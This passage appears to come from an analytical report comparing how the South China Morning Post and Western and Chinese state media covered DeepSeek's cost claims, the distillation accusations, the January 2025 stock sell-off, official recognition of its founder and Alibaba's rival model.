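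A fair comparison sets one training run against another. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the tens of millions of dollars. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper to train, which is a real achievement but much less than the headlines suggested. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, made the same point in written testimony to the US House science committee, saying it is unfair to compare DeepSeek's US$5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need for development as a whole. However, he wrongly listed post-training among the costs left out of DeepSeek's figure, which included US$10,000 for it.

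"Low-cost" also came to mean both the cost of training a model and the price of using it. DeepSeek charged US$2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged US$60 for o1's. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin. R1 was cheap for customers, but its price was poor evidence of what DeepSeek had spent.

### The *Nature* paper

DeepSeek published R1's training cost eight months after releasing the model, in the supplement to a peer-reviewed *Nature* article on 17 September 2025. It put the cost at US$294,000. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips. At US$2 per GPU-hour, US$294,000 would pay for 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on those chips.

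*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes several stages in this added training. The team first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and applied reinforcement learning. The team then trained the model on reasoning and other material so that it could also write well. Finally, they used more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless.

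Epoch AI had guessed in early 2025 that this extra training cost about US$1 million, but it had to assume how many problems the model attempted in each round. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek wasn't disclosing how much computing R1 used because the amount would reveal how many chips it had. If US$294,000 is right, DeepSeek had little to hide about the final training, but that figure is its own. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, written by a published critic of the *Nature* article, questions the article's claims of cost-efficiency and recommends independent auditing.

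The two figures add up to US$5.87 million, the estimated cost of the chip time for the final training of V3 and R1. Like the V3 figure, this total excludes what DeepSeek spent on staff, buying chips and earlier experiments.

Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, led with the new US$294,000 figure, while *Nature*'s own news story, republished by Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, added that this came on top of about US$6 million for the base model. Without the base-model cost, readers could easily have repeated January's mistake with an even smaller number.

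The SCMP also covered other parts of the paper. On 20 September it reported DeepSeek's warning that malicious users can "jailbreak" open models, or get around their safeguards. Its article *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), published two days later, covers the eight referees, the submission on 14 February and the way DeepSeek kept test questions out of the training data. The article does not mention the US$294,000 figure, which was five days old by then and may have appeared elsewhere in the newspaper. Its tone is warm, and it presents the decision to seek peer review as a sign of DeepSeek's confidence without attributing that view to anyone. The newspaper would hardly have run the jailbreaking story, though, if it had been set on promoting DeepSeek.

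### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

If DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, its low cost would partly reflect OpenAI's spending. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of this, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Distillation is common, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, as Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) explained. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

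In a story that Lincoln Daily News carried as *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot*, the Associated Press noted that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but did not show how they knew.

DeepSeek answered in its exchanges with *Nature*'s referees. According to the Scientific American article, the researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model, V3, had trained on web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. The denial is fairly narrow because it leaves open how much of OpenAI's output V3 trained on.

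Two outside experts found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who had refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. The evidence therefore favours DeepSeek on R1's reasoning, but the question remains open for V3 because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

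OpenAI widened the charge in February 2026. In a memo to the US House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models and train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle carried as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The memo was a competitor's complaint about newer methods and a later model, so it cannot settle how DeepSeek made R1.

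The SCMP came close to the subject several times. Feng's "doubts" about training methodology may allude to it. On 3 September 2025 the paper reported DeepSeek's statement that its pre-training data came "mainly" from public sources, and sensibly kept "mainly" in quotation marks. Its article on peer review quotes Sun and describes the exchanges with the referees, but omits one of the most newsworthy parts of those exchanges, the denial about OpenAI.

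In 2026 the SCMP also published a Chinese response to a House committee report on distillation. The report had called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In an SCMP opinion piece, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Centre of International Security and Strategy, treated the report as a sign of hardening attitudes.

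## How did it report the reactions in China and the US, and how did its framing differ from Western coverage?

The SCMP and Western news organisations gave much the same figures for the sell-off but emphasised different things. The SCMP mostly presented DeepSeek as a successful product and a reason to look again at Chinese shares. Reuters and The Washington Post turned quickly to America's AI lead and export controls. The Western outlets also disagreed with each other, most sharply over whether the Chinese state was behind the company.

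### The sell-off and the rally

Jiang and colleagues wrote that the selling on 27 January wiped out nearly US$1 trillion in technology stocks, including US$600 billion from Nvidia. Reuters put Nvidia's loss at US$592.7 billion, in a report that Dawn ran as *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). The loss was the largest in one day for any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set the September before. Dou, Gregg and colleagues (2025) put it at US$589 billion in *Trump calls China’s DeepSeek AI app a ‘wake-up call’*, a Washington Post story that a blog reposted. All three figures describe the same fall of just under 17 per cent, so the small differences probably come from rounding and from the number of shares each source counted.

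The Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, fell 3.1 per cent. Other companies that had gained from the AI boom fell further, with the chipmaker Broadcom losing 17.4 per cent and the electricity supplier Vistra 28.3 per cent. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed fewer chips, it would also need fewer data centres and less power. The Dow Jones index, which has fewer technology shares, rose 0.6 per cent that day, so the sell-off reflected doubts about AI spending rather than a general panic. Some analysts thought these doubts were misplaced, including Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank, who told clients that cheaper AI would probably mean more AI.

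Chinese shares rose on the day of the sell-off. Vishnoi and Hsu (2025), in *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, reported for Bloomberg that the Hang Seng Tech Index of Hong Kong-listed technology companies climbed by as much as 2 per cent that day. On the mainland, Merit Interactive, which had said it used DeepSeek's model in marketing, rose by the exchange's daily limit.

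The SCMP followed this rally closely. On 6 February Zhang, in *DeepSeek fuels Chinese tech stock rally as valuation gap narrows*, reported that the index had gained more than 10 per cent in two weeks. Zhang wrote that the rally might continue because investors were paying 20.5 times annual earnings for the companies in the index, against 41.4 times for the seven American technology giants. A strategist at the American fund manager Invesco said the gap in valuations was narrowing, as was the gap in AI.

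About a week later Zhang, in *Hong Kong stocks hit 4-month high as DeepSeek-driven revaluation takes hold*, cited forecasts from UBS and Morgan Stanley that the rally had further to go. The two banks are useful sources for a market report, but they earn money when people invest. Caixin Global's *As Hong Kong Stocks Surge, Foreign Investors Stay on Sidelines* (2025) was more cautious. It reported that the technology index was up 37 per cent for the year by 26 February, but that many longer-term foreign investors had not bought in.

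The rally also included the paper's owner. In the first article, Zhang noted that Alibaba, "the owner of the Post", had outpaced the market after adding DeepSeek's model to its cloud services. According to the second, Alibaba's shares rose more than 8 per cent after the SCMP reported that the company would work with Apple on AI for iPhones in China.

### Recognition in Beijing

On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang was one of nine speakers at a symposium with Premier Li Qiang on the government's draft annual work report. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*, the others included an economist, a banker, two robotics specialists, an expert on ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. The official summary included almost nothing about what they discussed.

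A week later, Jiang's SCMP story *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store* mentioned the meeting in the caption to a picture from the state broadcaster CCTV. The caption said that Liang "was invited to meet Chinese Premier Li Qiang last week", without adding any interpretation.

Reuters gave the invitation much more weight. In a profile that Business Recorder ran as *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, the Reuters reporter took it as a sign that Beijing recognised DeepSeek's role in "potentially upending the global AI order, in China's favour". One invitation is weak evidence for that, especially as Beijing must have sent it before R1 had caused any stir abroad. The guest list also suggests that officials wanted a range of successful people, not a council on AI strategy. Still, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had attended the equivalent meeting a year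 earlier, so Liang had taken a place that once went to the head of a far bigger company.

ChinaTalk gave the most balanced reading, saying that official favour could bring DeepSeek investment and government contracts but also closer supervision, perhaps including a "golden share" (a small state holding with special rights over a company).

Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, made the strongest claim of government support in *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025). It inferred support "at the highest level" from the symposium and from High-Flyer's status as a "National High-tech Enterprise", which brings tax breaks and research subsidies. The status is weak evidence, since hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have it.

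On 17 February Liang also attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs. *China's Xi holds rare meet with business leaders amid US tech rivalry* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick, mentions DeepSeek alongside Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. State media did not at first list Liang among the guests. A social media account belonging to the state-owned China Media Group confirmed that he was there, according to *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* in The Standard, another Hong Kong newspaper. Fortune (2025), citing a state news agency report, listed six executives who spoke, and Liang was not among them.

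The more striking guest was Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public life after regulators halted the share listing of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, in November 2020. Analysts told Fortune that the meeting was a "symbolic" end to the crackdown on technology companies. Alibaba, which owns the SCMP, therefore had a stake in how people interpreted the meeting, which much of the world covered as a DeepSeek story.

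### The argument in Washington

President Trump said on 27 January that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call" for American industry. Headlines around the world repeated the phrase, but his other remarks were fairly cheerful. According to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025), he called a cheaper method "a positive", because American companies could use it too and spend less.

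His officials and allies blamed the previous president, Joe Biden. A White House spokeswoman told Dou and colleagues that Biden's policies had failed to limit access to American technology. In *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, Seddiq quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying those policies had "impeded" American leadership. The spokeswoman's complaint suggests a need for stricter rules, while Cruz's suggests a need for looser ones.

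Policy researchers were also divided. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published a week later, rejected the view that the controls had backfired and called for smarter ones.

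DeepSeek's history does not settle this dispute. It trained V3 on H800s, which the US had allowed into China, so the model is much better evidence of what a skilled team could do with permitted chips than of what it could do under a strict ban. Liang had also told Waves that the ban on advanced chips was his main problem, which suggests that the controls were hurting DeepSeek.

Congress leaned towards tighter export controls. On 30 January the leaders of the House committee on China asked the national security adviser to consider controls on the chips that DeepSeek relied on, and to look harder at shipments through third countries. In their statement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), they also warned of risks to Americans' data. In April the committee published a report on DeepSeek and wrote to Nvidia's chief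 executive about DeepSeek's possible use of Nvidia chips. The report's proposals included incentives for people in the industry to report violations of the controls, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025).

The SCMP addressed the rivalry directly in Zhuang and Zhang's article on what DeepSeek meant for the "US-China tech war". Its market coverage treated US restrictions more as background, with Zhang citing fund managers who were impressed by Chinese innovation "despite various US curbs". An investor in Hong Kong would see the controls as an obstacle that a Chinese company had apparently overcome, while a congressman would see them as a policy that might need repair.

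### The pattern before DeepSeek

This difference in emphasis is older than DeepSeek. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, compared how The Washington Post and the SCMP framed AI, China and the US. They analysed 3,055 articles, partly by hand and partly with software that identified names, such as those of countries and companies, and used lists of words to detect recurring frames.

The SCMP and The Washington Post both portrayed AI as powerful and versatile, but they differed on risk and conflict. The Washington Post appeared more critical of the technology, while the SCMP presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

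A sample of that size is good evidence that the two newspapers differed, but it does not explain why. The SCMP has many readers in finance and trade, and The Washington Post has many in government. Each could have developed its usual framing by writing for those readers, without pressure from an owner or a state. The method measures which themes appear together, so it also cannot show which newspaper was right about AI.

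### The same events in different papers

A few articles about DeepSeek's App Store ranking and its founder allow a closer comparison. They are a convenience sample, made up of the first usable article on each topic that a web search returned from each of the SCMP, Reuters and a large American newspaper. They show how the framing could differ, but not how often it did.

For DeepSeek's App Store ranking, the Western stories compared here are a Reuters report, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store*, and a Washington Post story by Dou and colleagues. For the founder, the American story is a New York Times profile, which The Star ran as *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025).

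| Article | Headline's emphasis | Main voices | Censorship, privacy, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, SCMP (Jiang) | Beating ChatGPT | DeepSeek's website, a Berkeley ranking | None in the opening paragraphs |
| App Store, Reuters (Free Malaysia Today) | Beating ChatGPT | DeepSeek, an app research firm | Export controls |
| App Store, Washington Post (Dou and colleagues) | Trump's warning | Trump, two of his officials, a market analyst | Export controls, military power |
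| Founder, SCMP (Jiang and colleagues) | A change in "China's narrative" | High-Flyer's 2022 statement | Chinese regulators' pressure on the fund |
| Founder, Reuters (Business Recorder) | Who Liang is | Liang's interviews with Waves | Export controls |
| Founder, New York Times (The Star) | Who Liang is | Liang's 36Kr interview, a consultant on hedge funds | China's crackdown on private business |

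Jiang's App Store story and the Reuters one have nearly the same headline but soon diverge. Jiang wrote about the product, noting that R1 was free to use without limit, while OpenAI charged US$200 a month for unlimited access to o1. Jiang also cited Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which placed R1 third, behind only two Google models. The Reuters story included no comparable independent evidence of R1's quality.

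By the third paragraph of its story, Reuters is discussing "US primacy in AI" and whether export controls work. It also warns that DeepSeek's statement about its chips and costs "has since been disputed". The story explains more than Jiang's article does about why Washington cared, but less about why people were downloading the app.

The Reuters and Washington Post stories both treat security as a question of chips and national power. Neither dwells on Chinese censorship or on what happens to users' data.

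The profiles differ in how they explain Liang's success. Reuters called him China's hope of escaping an "ever-tightening noose" of American controls. The New York Times stressed problems within China. Peter Alexander, who researches Chinese hedge funds at the consultancy Z-Ben Advisors, told the newspaper that DeepSeek began as a side project to keep High-Flyer's PhDs busy and went "into overdrive" when the fund had to close its main investment product in February 2024. His account, which comes from outside the company, is less flattering than Liang's own talk of curiosity.

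The SCMP's article is closer here to the New York Times than to Reuters. The SCMP opens with a trader under pressure from Chinese regulators and jokes that, after denying he had caused a crash in Chinese shares, he went on to cause one in America.

The New York Times also wrote that DeepSeek had "no apparent state backing" and that Liang was not an insider. Three days earlier, Radio Free Asia had described official support at the highest level. Any comparison between the SCMP and "the Western press" therefore depends on which of these accounts one uses.

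### How Communist Party media told it

Communist Party media provide a third point of comparison. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) studied 27 commentaries in Chinese and 15 articles in Italian, published over about two months in two online editions of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. She used software to find words that were unusually frequent in the Chinese texts, then read those texts closely.

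The Chinese commentaries treat DeepSeek as an example of what the nation can do under the Party. They often group it with five other companies as the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", and they hardly mention Liang. Only one commentary discusses the company's technical innovation and its staff at length. The commentaries focus mostly on the open weights, which they present as proof of China's generosity towards poorer countries and contrast with America's "small yard, high walls", a phrase for its tight restrictions on a limited set of technologies. The Italian edition is bolder, and one article describes DeepSeek as having shaken the "invincibility" of American technology.

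The SCMP's reporters wrote at length about Liang, named individual engineers, explained the models and eventually quoted people who doubted the cost figures. In these respects its coverage resembles that of Reuters and Bloomberg far more than that of the People's Daily. It comes closest to the Party's theme in phrases such as "changed China's narrative", which present a company's success as a national one.

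The contrast is partly one of genre, because commentaries in any country contain less reporting than news stories. Differing from the People's Daily is also a low standard for a Hong Kong newspaper to meet. And not all state media ignored the founder. On the day of the sell-off, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences published *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), a profile of him with a picture from the symposium.

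### When is a frame a bias?

A short news story can't cover everything, so a journalist has to choose a focus. A technology reporter in Beijing will naturally write about the app, while a team in Washington will ask the White House for comment, and both stories can be accurate. If the SCMP wrote more about gains in Hong Kong and American newspapers wrote more about losses in New York, each was covering the market its readers invest in.

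Showing bias would take stronger evidence, such as repeated mistakes that favour the same side or an important fact that a reporter knew and left out. The SCMP's early habit of stating DeepSeek's training cost as fact comes closest, because it made a Chinese company look good. But Fortune made a worse error with the same figure by attributing it to R1, so haste explains the SCMP's habit at least as well as bias does.

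This defence is limited, because a newspaper can mislead by emphasis without printing anything false if it leaves the same awkward subjects to other outlets month after month. Testing for that would require coding all of the SCMP's DeepSeek articles, and a comparable set from elsewhere, the way Nguyen and Hekman coded theirs.

### Alibaba's answer to DeepSeek

The worry about ownership is easier to test where Alibaba, the SCMP's owner, had a direct interest. On 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off, Alibaba claimed that its new model, Qwen2.5-Max, was better than DeepSeek's V3, so the SCMP had to report its owner's claim about a widely discussed rival. (Caixin dates the upgrade a day earlier.)

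In *Alibaba launches new AI model that it says outperforms DeepSeek*, Zhou handled the company's claim properly. The headline and first sentence both attribute the claim to Alibaba, and the first sentence also calls DeepSeek "China's hottest start-up". The second paragraph ends by stating that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post. Zhou names the tests behind the comparison and makes clear that the results came from Alibaba's cloud division.

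Reuters was equally careful about attribution but paid more attention to Alibaba's motive. Its report, which Dawn published as *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025), noted that Alibaba had chosen to release the model on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese people are at home with their families. Reuters took this as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its Chinese rivals. Zhou mentioned the holiday to explain why Alibaba's shares were not trading in Hong Kong, and reported that they had risen in New York.

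Alibaba had also chosen which DeepSeek model to compare Qwen2.5-Max with. The Standard's *Alibaba launches advanced AI model to rival GPT 4* noted that the company had left out R1. This was technically fair, because Qwen2.5-Max, like V3, was not a reasoning model. But R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and readers who saw "outperforms DeepSeek" could easily have thought that Alibaba had beaten R1.

The SCMP cleared this up in a later story, *Alibaba's updated Qwen AI model overtakes DeepSeek's V3 in chatbot ranking*. The headline again mentions only the DeepSeek model that Alibaba had beaten, but the paper's social media summary of the story gives the Chatbot Arena rankings for all three models, with Qwen2.5-Max seventh, V3 ninth and R1 still well ahead in third.
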